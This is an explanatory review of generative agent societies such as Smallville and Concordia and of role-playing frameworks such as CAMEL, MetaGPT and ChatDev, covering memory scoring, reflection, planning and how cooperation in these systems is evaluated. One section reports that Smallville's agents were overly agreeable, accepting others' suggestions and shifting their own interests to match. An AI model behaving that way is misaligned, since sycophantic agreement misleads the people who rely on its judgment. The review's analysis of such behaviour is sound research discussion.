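# Generative agent societies and role-playing multi-agent frameworks: what they show about cooperation and how well their behaviour is grounded

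## What are generative agent societies and role-playing frameworks?

A generative agent is a simulated character whose words and actions come from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A generative agent society is a group of these characters that affect one another over time in a shared environment, such as a small town, a fishery, a market or a social network. A role-playing framework is software that gives several agents fixed roles and a conversation protocol so that they work together to complete a task such as writing a computer program. Researchers have built many systems of both kinds since 2023 and often report that the agents cooperate.

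### Models, prompts and personas

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and a program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Each pick involves chance, so the same input can produce different outputs. The model keeps no record of earlier exchanges, so whatever an agent "remembers" is text that a program has stored and put back into the input. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines this type of agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the ordinary code that assembles the input, processes the output and keeps track of the agent's state. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that behaviour comes from the model, the harness and their setting together.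 A finding about some agents therefore may not apply to the model inside them.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer writes and the harness places before everything else in the input. For a customer-service chatbot, it might set out the tone and the refund policy. For a simulation, it usually describes the situation, the actions open to the agent and the form of the reply. The prompt affects only the output that follows it and doesn't change the trained network. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues note in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) that language models are quite sensitive to small differences in phrasing. A sentence that a researcher meant as neutral scene-setting can therefore change how a whole group of agents behaves.

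A persona is the part of the prompt that describes who the agent is, including its name, occupation, traits, relationships and goals. For example, Ruth might be a retired teacher who keeps bees and has fallen out with her neighbour. Researchers write personas by hand, generate them with a language model, or draw them from survey data. A detailed persona does not guarantee an accurate portrayal. In their review of the field, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) cite studies in which models impersonating members of a social group produced exaggerated stereotypes of that group.

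Instruction tuning is further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After the initial training, developers train the model on examples of instructions with good answers. They then usually adjust it towards answers that people prefer. Plaat and colleagues list this second stage separately, as preference alignment, but the two together produce the helpful and polite manner that users know. This training matters a great deal for any study of cooperation, because even an agent cast as a ruthless trader runs on a model that has been trained extensively to be agreeable.

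### The older tradition of agent-based models

Social scientists simulated societies long before language models existed. In an agent-based model, the researcher writes rules for individual agents, places them in an environment where they interact, and watches what pattern the group forms. Larooij and Törnberg trace the method in social science to the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked without a computer. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) laid out a row of 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order. Each required that at least half of its eight nearest neighbours be of its own kind. Twenty-six of the 70 started out discontented. Each in turn moved to the nearest place that met its demand, which made some others discontented, and after two rounds everyone was content. By then the row consisted of six solid blocks, and about 81 per cent of neighbours were alike, far more than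 the half that each individual had required. A row of alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone.

Schelling called the exercise "too abstract and artificial" to depict real people choosing houses. He also left out organised discrimination and income differences, and acknowledged that both might deserve attention before his own subject. Later critics complained that the model made segregation look natural and hid causes such as structural racism. This is a fair objection to how people have used the model, but less fair as an objection to the paper.

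The political scientist Robert Axelrod applied the method to cooperation in 1986. He studied social dilemmas, in which each member of a group gains by taking more or giving less, but all are worse off if everyone does so. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) describe his game in full in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Twenty agents each get a chance to defect. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 loses 1. An agent therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the others do. But if all 20 defect, each ends the round with 3 − 19 = −16 points, compared with 0 if none defect.

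Axelrod then let agents punish. An agent that sees a defection can give up 2 points to take 9 from the culprit. An agent's strategy consists of two numbers, its boldness (how readily it defects when others may be watching) and its vengefulness (how often it punishes). The best-scoring strategies leave more copies in the next generation, with occasional random changes. Axelrod concluded that cooperation would usually collapse under these rules, because punishing loses points and an agent does better by leaving it to others. So he added a *metanorm*, under which agents also punish those who fail to punish a defection, and found that this could prevent defection if the starting conditions were favourable enough.

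Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt Axelrod's program, ran it for much longer, and got the opposite result. With his own settings, metanorms failed to prevent defection most of the time in the long run, and the starting conditions stopped mattering. Slight changes to the settings, or to assumptions Axelrod had made arbitrarily, could also reverse his conclusion. His influential account of how cooperation survives had rested on runs that were too short, but they did not blame him, because the computing power needed for their check was unavailable in 1986.

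The best-known artificial society of the period is Sugarscape, which Epstein and Axtell described in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996). Its agents live in a landscape where sugar stands for food. According to MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life*, an agent's eyesight, sex and metabolic rate are fixed for life, while its wealth, health, marital status and cultural identity can change. Simple local rules produced group formation, the spread of culture, combat and trade.

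This tradition faced two complaints for decades. The first was that its psychology was thin. The theory described adaptive, goal-seeking individuals, but the programs mostly contained "if this, then that" rules, with little room for beliefs, memories or stories. Some modellers defended the simplicity because it lets a reader see exactly which assumption produces which pattern. The second complaint was that validation was weak, because modellers seldom checked their simulations against evidence about what they were meant to represent. Larooij and Törnberg recount that modellers often chose rules that merely seemed sensible to them, and built models too particular to compare with one another. Even a successful model shows only that a mechanism *could* produce a pattern, since several different mechanisms may produce the same one.

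### What language models changed

With a language model, the researcher no longer has to write the decision rules. The model takes a description of the agent and its situation and returns a decision, often with reasons in plain English. Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, saw this as a way around an old limitation. A rule-based agent designed for a financial market might be useless in a simulated election campaign, whereas a language model can produce plausible behaviour in either. The agents can also gossip, bargain and misunderstand one another in conversations that a researcher can read.

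This partly answers the complaint about thin psychology but probably makes the one about validation worse. Researchers can inspect Schelling's rule, but not the rule by which a network with billions of parameters makes a choice. Larooij and Törnberg add a difficulty that hand-coded agents did not pose. The model's training text includes the social-science literature, so a simulation may reproduce a famous finding because the model has absorbed reports of it.

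In multi-agent reinforcement learning, programs typically start with no knowledge of social life and learn by trial and reward, so any cooperation they show must have formed during training in that environment. Language-model agents, by contrast, start with expectations about how people behave and ought to behave, which Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) call implicit social priors in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*. They connect this to the old debate in psychology over whether the person or the situation explains behaviour, and propose studying how the two interact.

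### Open worlds and shared tasks

In an open-ended society, agents live in a simulated world, and researchers study what habits, groups or norms form among them. Van Duijn and colleagues compare this work to ethnography. The standard example is Smallville, the town of 25 agents that started the field in 2023. In a role-playing framework, agents play assigned roles to complete a task. CAMEL (also 2023), for example, pairs two agents in complementary roles. Researchers ask how well the team performs and whether another division of labour would do better.

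They also treat the difference as one of degree, and the systems support this view. In AgentVerse, a framework with a fixed sequence of problem-solving stages, agents volunteered help and yielded to criticism without being designed to do either. OASIS, a social media simulator that can hold up to a million agents, runs on top of CAMEL's role-playing software. Many experiments on cooperation fall in between, because they give the agents no team roles but fix the game, the payoffs and the order of play.

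### Cooperation, coordination and compliance

Experiments need a narrower definition of cooperation than the everyday one, which covers any group that gets something done. An agent cooperates when it takes on a burden, or passes up a gain, for the benefit of others or the group. For example, a person cooperates by scrubbing a shared kitchen when it would be easier to leave it to their flatmates. Coordination means matching actions where interests do not conflict, as when drivers all keep to the right and none would gain by switching to the left. Compliance means doing as told, such as filling in a timesheet because a manager requires it.

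The literature uses these terms more loosely. Van Duijn and colleagues use both "pure coordination" and "pure cooperation" for games in which no player has a competing interest. They conclude that a player that fails such a game lacks the ability, since it had no reason to hold back. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the classic two-player social dilemma, failure could mean either poor coordination or the pursuit of private gain. Success in a dilemma is also ambiguous when the player runs on an instruction-tuned model, because the player may have given something up for the group or complied with a hint in the prompt.

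Much of what happens in a role-playing framework is coordination and compliance by these definitions. Two agents that write a program together usually have nothing of their own to lose, and their prompts assign them the joint task. Their success may be technically impressive without bearing on whether they would share a scarce resource.

Cooperation is *emergent* if it arises from the agents' interaction and is not in their instructions, built into the procedure, or already shown by a single agent questioned alone. It is *engineered* if it can be traced to what designers supplied, whether instructions, roles, turn order, information or training. Schelling's blocks clearly show emergence, though of segregation rather than cooperation, because the rule required only half of a block's neighbours to be like it, but about four-fifths were in the final row. Emergence is harder to establish with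 language models. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that when a group of agents settles on a norm, it is unclear whether the norm formed in the interaction or came from the training text. Mixed cases are likely. For example, agents may bring a general disposition to share but still work out between them who gets what.

### Three kinds of grounding

Behavioural grounding is the connection between an agent's behaviour and something outside the text generator. Behaviour can be grounded in human data, as when a researcher compares the agents' contributions to a common fund with those of real players. It can be grounded in a mechanism, if the process that produces it corresponds to one known from cognitive science, such as a memory that fades or a habit that strengthens with reward. It can also be grounded in consequences, so that an agent's choices determine what it has left and whether it can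 continue. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation environment for studying agents' cooperation under survival pressure, is a recent example of grounding in consequences.

An agent can have one of these ties without the others. Sugarscape's agents starved if they ran out of sugar, so their choices had consequences, but their psychology was minimal. A language-model agent might match the average human contribution almost exactly because the model was trained on published results, even though no human-like process produced the number and the agent had nothing at stake.

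### What the simulations are for

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the study. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of social simulations with language models, distinguishes several aims. Some researchers want to know what groups of AI agents do, including whether they show human social behaviour unprompted. Others use the agents as stand-ins for people, to learn whether some factor would change how humans behave. Others want to engineer a particular behaviour and don't need it to arise spontaneously.

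Whether a prompt's wording is appropriate depends on its purpose and on the exact question being studied. In a study of whether agents cooperate unprompted, a system prompt that tells them to "work for the good of the group" spoils the result. This is goal injection, wording that asks for the behaviour the study reports. For a company that wants its software agents to work well together, the same sentence is part of the product. Similarly, giving most agents selfish personas would prejudge a general study of contributions to a common fund, but it is legitimate when the researcher wants to know how selfish individuals behave in that setting.

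Agents that behave unlike people are poor stand-ins for them, but the difference is not a flaw when the aim is to study groups of AI agents for their own sake. Such groups are worth studying because, as Ferrarotti and colleagues observe, agents are beginning to interact with one another with increasing autonomy. Twenty copies of a single model are a poor simulation of a village, since real villagers differ far more than the copies do, but they may be a very good simulation of a firm that has deployed twenty copies of the same model.

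## How does a generative agent remember, reflect and plan, and what did the first agent town show?

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a small video-game village whose 25 characters all run on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. The village has houses, a college dormitory, shops, a park, a bar and a café. The model could not take in a character's whole history at once, and a long history could distract it, so much of the architecture is there to choose which small part of a character's past goes into each prompt.

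### The memory stream

Each agent starts as one paragraph that the researchers wrote by hand. John Lin's, for example, describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, names his wife and son, and lists what he knows about several neighbours. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as a separate memory.

These phrases are the first entries in the agent's memory stream, a list of its experiences in plain English. As the game runs, the program adds an observation for each thing the agent does or sees nearby. Many are dull, such as "The refrigerator is empty". The program stores each entry with the times it was created and last retrieved.

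When an agent has to make a decision, the program scores its memories against the current situation and puts as many of the highest-scoring ones into the prompt as will fit. One part of the score is recency, which falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. Another is importance, which the language model rates from 1 to 10 when the memory is created. The rating prompt's examples are brushing one's teeth for a 1 and a break-up for a 10.

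Relevance, the remaining part, measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. A language model converts each into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the program calculates how nearly the two lists point in the same direction (their cosine similarity). If a student is discussing a chemistry test, memories of the teacher should score high and memories of breakfast low.

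These three measures come on different scales. The program therefore rescales each one so that the lowest value among the agent's memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and then adds them with equal weights:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Suppose Isabella Rodriguez, who runs the café, is thinking about a party and has only three memories. An hour ago she wiped a table (A), a day ago she decided to hold the party (B), and three days ago she heard a friend offer to help with decorations (C). The program has not retrieved any of these memories since.

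| Memory | Hours | Recency before scaling | Importance rating | Similarity | Scaled recency | Scaled importance | Scaled relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wiped a table | 1 | 0.995 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B: decided on the party | 24 | 0.887 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.64 |
| C: offer of help | 72 | 0.697 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

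Memory B's recency, for instance, is 0.995²⁴, or 0.887, which scales to (0.887 − 0.697) / (0.995 − 0.697) = 0.64. The decision to hold the party scores highest by a wide margin, and the old offer of help scores slightly higher than the recent memory of the wiped table.

Scaling affects the scores more than the formula suggests. Recency takes almost six game days to halve, yet memory C scores zero for recency because it is the oldest of the three. Scores also depend on what else the agent remembers. If Isabella gained a new memory with an importance of 10, the scaled importance of her party decision would drop from 1.00 to 0.75. Recency is measured from the last retrieval, so memories that an agent uses often stay recent.

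### Reflection

An agent that relies only on its observations sometimes makes odd choices. Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, had to name one acquaintance to spend an hour with. He picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he met often but only in passing. To choose better, the program has to draw conclusions from what Klaus has seen and done.

An agent reflects when the importance ratings of its recent events add up to more than 150. That takes about 75 events rated 2, or 19 rated 8. In practice, agents reflected two or three times a day. The program gives the model the agent's 100 most recent memories and asks for the three most salient questions those memories could answer, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and asks the model for five insights, with the numbers of the statements that support each one.

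One such insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The program stores each insight in the memory stream like any other memory, so later reflections can build on it. When he could draw on these reflections, Klaus chose Maria Lopez, who was also working hard on research.

Errors can build on one another in the same way. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, calls this self-reinforcing error and treats it as the central risk of reflective memory, since a false conclusion can influence decisions for as long as the agent runs. One remedy in the survey is to make the agent cite specific episodes for each reflection. Smallville's prompt already included a request for citations, but Park and colleagues describe no step that checks whether the cited memories support the insight.

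### Planning, reacting and talking

When a model chooses an agent's actions one at a time, each can be plausible but the day as a whole may not make sense. Without a plan, Klaus ate lunch at noon, 12:30 and one. So the program has the model plan each agent's day in advance. The model receives a summary of the agent's character and previous day, then writes an outline in five to eight parts. The outline for Eddy Lin, John's son and a music student, might include classes at ten and work on a composition from one to five.

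The program then prompts the model to divide the outline into hour-long pieces, and each piece into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. Eddy's afternoon now includes a snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05. The program also stores plans in the memory stream, where it can retrieve them alongside observations and reflections.

Agents can also change their plans. When John comes home and sees Eddy walking in the garden, the program retrieves what John knows about his son and uses the model to summarise it: Eddy is composing a piece for class and likes to walk while he thinks about music. The program then prompts the model for whether John should react. The output is that John should ask Eddy about the composition, and the program rewrites the rest of John's plan from that moment.

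If the reaction involves speaking to someone, the program generates the conversation one line at a time until one of the speakers ends it. Each line draws on the speaker's memories of the other person and on what both have said so far. What John says becomes part of Eddy's memory stream, and Eddy may repeat it to others later, which is how news travels through the town.

Finally, the program has to turn sentences into movement. It stores the town as a tree of buildings, rooms and objects, and prompts the model to choose a building, then a room, then an object. Each agent has its own copy of the parts it has seen, which can go out of date. After an action, the model outputs the object's new state. When Isabella makes an espresso, for example, the coffee machine changes from "off" to "brewing coffee".

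### How believable were the agents?

Park and colleagues first tested the agents individually by interviewing them. The 25 questions covered what the agents knew about themselves, what they remembered and planned, how they would react to events such as a burning breakfast, and what they had concluded about others. One hundred raters each watched a replay of one agent's life, with access to its full memory stream, and ranked five sets of answers from most to least believable.

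Four sets of answers came from the full system and three ablations, versions with parts removed. The fifth came from crowdworkers recruited online, who watched the same replay and answered in the character's voice. The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a system for rating video-game players.

| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
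| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memory. The paper also reports a gap of eight standard deviations between the best and worst versions of the system. Those deviations describe TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating, not how much the raters disagreed, so the gap is less dramatic than it sounds.

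In the ablations, all four versions of an agent answered interview questions from memories that the full system had collected over two days. The researchers blocked access to some of those memories only during the interview. The results therefore show how memory, planning and reflection improve an agent's answers, but not how an agent would have behaved over the two days without them. Park and colleagues expect that the differences would have been larger if the agents had run without these components from the start, which seems reasonable.

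"Believable" is a term from animation and game design. A believable character gives an illusion of life, as a good Disney character does, and Park and colleagues note that their own talk of agents "acting" is shorthand that doesn't imply human-like agency. The raters judged whether an answer suited a character they had watched. They did not judge whether a real person in that position would have said the same thing, let alone whether a real town would have developed as Smallville did. The answers that real people wrote came fourth out of five, so sounding believable in this test is clearly different from being human. (The crowdworkers provided a check on basic competence and were not expert writers.)

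Agents also gave believable answers that were wrong. Isabella knew that her neighbour Sam Moore was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko Yamamoto said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the 18th-century economist of the same name. Agents sometimes retrieved only part of a memory. Tom Moreno remembered that he should discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but was not sure whether there was a party.

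### Two days in Smallville

For their other test, the researchers let all 25 agents interact for two game days and then questioned each one. At the start, only Isabella knew she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café, and only Sam knew he was running for mayor. By the end, 13 agents knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. The researchers looked for the conversation in which each agent had heard the news and found that none had made it up.

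The agents also got to know one another. Network density, the share of all possible pairs in which each agent knows of the other, rose from 0.167 to 0.74. In a town of 25 agents, that is an increase from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to 222. Network density does not measure friendship or trust.

Isabella spent the day before the party inviting people and decorating, with help from Maria. Maria invited Klaus, whom she secretly liked. Of the 12 invited agents, five came. Three others gave reasons for staying away. The painter Rajiv Patel, for example, was busy with an upcoming show. The remaining four said they were interested but had not planned to go.

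The researchers scripted some of this. The paper's fuller account acknowledges that they gave Maria her crush on Klaus, which makes the pair's date less surprising, although its introduction attributes the whole event to a single suggestion. They also wrote the time and place of the party into Isabella's intention, and they supplied Sam's candidacy and many existing friendships. They wrote a good deal of goodwill into the personas too. John "loves to help people", and Eddy is "friendly, outgoing, hospitable". The researchers did not script who would tell whom, who would help with the decorations or who would turn up.

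The party was mostly coordination, as the previous section defines it. The guests had to arrive at the same place at the same time, but they gave up little to do so, since an agent that neglects its work in Smallville doesn't lose its job or go hungry. Maria's help looks more like cooperation, though she gave up nothing that mattered later. The study has no control in which a lone agent outside the town receives the same invitation, so it is hard to tell how much of the agents' willingness came from their interaction and how much the model would have shown anyway.

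Park and colleagues report a single run, which took several days and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. Another run might have produced quite different numbers. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) later tried to reproduce the original numbers with a much simpler method. It collected a DeepSeek model's decisions about whether to pass on an invitation and whether to attend, fitted a simple probability formula to each type of decision, and simulated word of mouth among 25 people. With about six acquaintances per person, an average of 11.4 people knew about the party and 4.5 attended, close to Smallville's 13 and 5.

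The match depends heavily on the assumed number of acquaintances. With four each, the news reached about seven people, with ten it reached about 19, and when everyone could talk to everyone it reached all 25. Smallville's densities imply about four acquaintances per agent at the start and 18 at the end, so six is plausible, but the data don't determine it. The number of informed agents therefore seems to depend largely on who meets whom, and it provides little evidence that spreading an invitation requires reflection or detailed planning.

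### Agents that rarely said no

Park and colleagues reported that the agents sometimes behaved oddly. Some started having lunch at the bar after learning of it, although the researchers had intended it for meeting later in the day. Others walked into shops that had closed. Some also walked into a single bathroom that was occupied, apparently because dormitory bathrooms usually hold several people. The researchers thought better descriptions of these places, such as "one-person bathroom", would probably fix such errors.

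The agents were stiffly polite and too cooperative, problems that are harder to fix and matter more for research on cooperation. Mei Lin often greeted her husband formally, asked about his day and ended by saying it had been good talking to him. When other agents suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to Isabella's party, she rarely said no, even though the ideas didn't fit her character. Over time her interests changed to match theirs, and she eventually said she was very interested in literature.

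Park and colleagues suggested instruction tuning as a possible cause. They did not run the town on a model without this training, so the explanation is plausible but untested. The architecture may have strengthened the effect, because once Isabella agrees to a suggestion, the conversation becomes a memory that the program may retrieve the next time she plans or describes herself.

If the explanation is right, the agents were disposed to agree before they had met anyone, so their friendliness can't be attributed to the town. Their agreeableness could also be shallow, since four agents expressed interest in coming to the party but never put it in their plans.

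### Concordia's game master

Smallville's designers had to draw a map and build a game around it. Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, makes it easier to set up other worlds by using a game master, as in tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where one player narrates what happens to the others. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes the library.

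An agent states what it intends to do, such as "Alice will go and buy cereal." The game master, which also runs on a language model and has its own memory, considers the state of the world and writes an *event statement* about what actually happened, for example that Alice went to the grocery store and met Bob in the cereal aisle. It then updates any quantities the experimenter has chosen to track, called grounded variables, and sends observations to the agents who would have noticed the event. The game master can tell Alice that the purchase is invalid if she has no money, and it decides who gets the last box if she and Bob both reach for it.

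Grounded variables, such as the number of fish left in a simulated fishery and each fisher's income, could give agents something to lose, which Smallville's agents lacked. But when the game master's language model determines the result of an action, the model's tendencies may affect both an agent's choice and its result. Concordia lets experimenters avoid this by writing ordinary code for the parts that need to be exact.

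Concordia's agents use the same kind of memory as Smallville's, but the designer chooses which other components to add, such as a plan, a sense of hunger or a bank balance. The design is based on the idea that people decide how to act by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person would do there. The agents compare the payoffs of different actions only if a component or prompt makes them do so. An agent that shares its catch may therefore be acting as the model predicts a fisher of that description would, without having worked out that sharing would benefit it.

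By 2025 the game master had become as customisable as the players. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes versions in which agents act simultaneously, in turn or at any time. It also distinguishes between users who want to compare AI systems, those who want to tell a good story and those who want to model the real world. The distinction is useful because a game master told to keep the plot interesting is poorly suited to running an experiment.

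### What later systems kept and changed

Smallville's basic design has lasted. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) says its lasting contribution is the principle that an agent manages its own memory, and sees the same principle in the files where modern coding agents keep notes for themselves. Many later systems use the retrieval formula, though usually with changes. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025), a design for chatbots that imitate a particular person, keeps the equal weights but can add points for chosen keywords. *AURA* (2026) gives importance a weight of 0.4 and the other two parts 0.3 each, and its agents reflect after every ten observations, regardless of their importance. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, stores what an agent knows about places in its general long-term memory, whereas Smallville kept a separate map.

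Such changes can alter what an agent remembers. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of a toolkit for agent-based models, keeps the 0.995 decay and the scaling from 0 to 1 but has no relevance score yet. If Isabella's three memories were scored this way, the wiped table would get 1.00 and the offer of help 0.50, which reverses their order. Without a relevance score, she would also recall the same memories whatever she was thinking about. Two simulations that both cite Smallville may therefore work differently.

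Other researchers have questioned the formula itself. *MEMOIR* (2026) criticises the importance rating for staying fixed once the model assigns it, even if a passing remark later turns out to matter. Its own system adjusts the rating according to how memories contribute to later answers. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes a more radical change, in which agents learn to manage their memories through reinforcement learning.

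It is also unclear how much the formula improves on simpler ones. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) compared several ways of choosing what a coding agent keeps in its limited working memory. With a Smallville-style score, agents repeated an earlier call an average of 0.75 times per task, compared with 1.125 times when the program discarded the oldest material first. But only eight of the 24 tasks were completed under every method, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.75). The Smallville-style method also needed 285 extra model calls to rate importance. Villagers may need a different kind of memory from coding agents, but the original interviews can't show whether the formula works better for them than a simpler retrieval method, because the full system was compared only with versions that had less memory.

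*Infected Smallville* (2025) ran the same 25 characters on GPT-4.1-mini to study how the threat of disease affects their social life around the party. It changed how agents decide to start a conversation because the earlier method often left out critical information and produced inaccuracies. After the original town study, Park led a project that based agents on interviews with real people instead of paragraphs about invented characters.

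The worlds have changed less, according to *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that most simulations still use closed environments with tasks that the designers set in advance, and that agents should be able to reshape their surroundings and institutions over time. Smallville's agents had no set task, but they lived within a fixed map where they could switch on the coffee machine but not open a second café.

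## How do role-playing frameworks get agents to work together?

The agents in a role-playing framework have a job to finish together, unlike the residents of Smallville. Four well-known frameworks appeared in 2023: CAMEL, MetaGPT, ChatDev and AgentVerse. They differ in which agents talk to each other, what the agents pass to each other and how much the designers decide in advance.

### CAMEL's user and assistant

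A person working with a chatbot has to keep typing the next instruction. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) set out to replace that person with a second agent. A human supplies only a rough idea and two roles. In their main example, the idea is a stock-trading bot, and the roles are a stock trader and a Python programmer. An agent called the task specifier then turns the idea into a concrete task, in which the bot should monitor social media for positive and negative comments about a stock and trade accordingly.

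The stock trader becomes the "AI user", which plans the work and gives instructions, and the programmer becomes the "AI assistant", which carries them out. The trader first tells the programmer to install the necessary software libraries. The programmer replies with the installation commands and the words "Next request." The trader then asks for the code that imports the libraries, and the exchange continues until the trader decides the task is done. Designers can also add a critic, human or AI, to choose between proposals.

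In symbols, if Mₜ is the whole conversation up to step t, the next instruction I and the next solution S are

Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)

where U is the AI user and A is the AI assistant. The program adds the new pair to the conversation and repeats the step. In the experiments, both agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo with different system prompts. Both also saw the whole conversation, so neither had information about the task that the other lacked. Because the program sends the growing conversation to the model again at every step, the cost rises roughly with the square of its length.

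### The inception prompt

Humans write prompts only before the conversation starts. After that, the two agents prompt each other, a technique that Li and colleagues call inception prompting, after the film *Inception*. In early trials, they saw four kinds of failure:

- **Role flipping:** the assistant began giving instructions, and the user followed them.
- **Repeated instructions:** the assistant repeated what the user had just asked for.
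- **Empty replies:** the assistant promised to do something ("I will...") and didn't do it.
- **Endless loops:** the agents kept thanking each other or saying goodbye. Sometimes they remarked that they were stuck and carried on anyway.

Much of the prompt is there to prevent these failures. Each agent's prompt is written as if its partner were speaking, so "I" in the assistant's prompt means the AI user. Li and colleagues explain the purpose of only some lines, so "probably" marks a likely purpose that they don't state.

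| Line in the assistant's prompt | What it is for |
|---|---|
| "Never forget you are a Python programmer and I am a stock trader" | Assigns the roles |
| "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" | Stops role flipping |
| "We share a common interest in collaborating to successfully complete a task" | Probably rules out conflicting aims |
| "You must help me to complete the task" | Probably makes helping a duty |
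| The task, then "Never forget our task!" | Probably stops the conversation from drifting |
| "I must instruct you based on your expertise and my needs" | Probably stops role flipping |
| "I must give you one instruction at a time" | Probably keeps each step manageable |
| "You must write a specific solution" | Probably stops repeated instructions and empty replies |
| Decline honestly if you can't carry out an instruction, and explain why | Stops harmful, false, illegal or misleading answers |
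| Start with "Solution:" and give specific examples | Stops empty replies and keeps the format consistent |
| End with "Next request." | Keeps the conversation going |

The user's prompt repeats most of these lines with the roles reversed, but a few are different:

| Line in the user's prompt | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Give instructions in only two forms, with or without an extra input | Produces pairs that developers can use to train other models |
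| "You should instruct me not ask me questions" | Probably stops role flipping |
| Keep giving instructions until the task is complete, then reply only with an agreed marker | Stops endless loops |
| Never use the marker until the task is solved | Probably stops the user from finishing too early |

The other sentences correct failures that Li and colleagues had observed, but the one about a common interest gives the agents a shared goal in advance. This is goal injection, though here it is part of the design.

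Li and colleagues used code as well as the prompt to end conversations, which guarantees that a conversation stops even if the agents keep saying goodbye to each other. The program ends a conversation if the user gives no instruction for three rounds, if the assistant gives an instruction, or if the user sends the end marker. It also stops at 40 messages or when either agent reaches the model's length limit.

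### How CAMEL's answers were judged

Li and colleagues had a language model generate 50 assistant roles, 50 user roles and 10 tasks for each pair of roles, which gave them 25,000 conversations. They sampled 100 of these general tasks and 100 programming tasks, and compared CAMEL's solution to each with a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo.

On the general tasks, human judges cast 453 votes without knowing the source of the answers. They preferred CAMEL's solution 76.3% of the time and the single answer 10.4% of the time, and called the rest a draw. With GPT-4 as the judge, CAMEL's solution won by 73% to 23% on the same tasks and by 76% to 24% on the programming tasks.

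These are large margins, but the comparison favoured CAMEL in two ways. Its agents could exchange up to 40 messages, while the single agent answered once. GPT-4, a stronger model than the one being tested, also condensed each CAMEL conversation into a final solution. Li and colleagues had sensible reasons for this, since it hid the format and fit long conversations into the model's input, but it may also have improved the answers. They had no control in which a single agent worked for equally long and GPT-4 summarised the result. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of two roles from the benefit of extra work and GPT-4's summarising.

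### MetaGPT, ChatDev and AgentVerse

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, thought that free conversation was a poor way to run a team. Their example of the problem is a product manager and an architect who exchange greetings and talk about lunch. They instead had agents follow the standard operating procedures of a software company. The product manager writes a requirements document, the architect turns it into a list of files and interfaces, and the project manager distributes the tasks. An engineer then writes the code, and a quality-assurance engineer writes tests for it.

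These agents publish documents and diagrams to a shared pool instead of chatting. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs. The architect, for example, mostly reads the product manager's requirements. An agent starts work only when every document it depends on has arrived.

The engineer can also run its code, read the errors and try again up to three times. With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval and 87.7% of MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises, on the first attempt. Running the code accounted for 5.4 percentage points of the MBPP score. A single agent could also run its code, so this part of the gain doesn't depend on using several agents.

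In *ChatDev* (2023), Qian, Liu and colleagues kept the conversation but restricted it to pairs. Their software company works through design, coding and testing, each divided into subtasks. In each subtask, an instructor and an assistant talk until they agree. Only their solution moves on to the next phase, so later agents don't have to read the whole discussion.

ChatDev uses CAMEL's inception prompting, but when an instruction is vague, the assistant temporarily takes the instructor's role and asks for details, such as the exact name of a software library. CAMEL's designers had tried to prevent assistants from asking questions because questions led to role flipping. The reversal is useful in ChatDev because its designers decided when it should happen.

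Qian and colleagues tested ChatDev, running on ChatGPT-3.5, with descriptions of 1,200 programs. About 88% of its programs ran, compared with 41% for MetaGPT and 36% for GPT-Engineer, a single-agent system. A program can run without doing what the user wanted, so they also used embeddings to compare the meaning of the code with the meaning of the request. The three systems scored between 0.76 and 0.80. Human judges, however, preferred ChatDev's software to GPT-Engineer's in 90% of comparisons.

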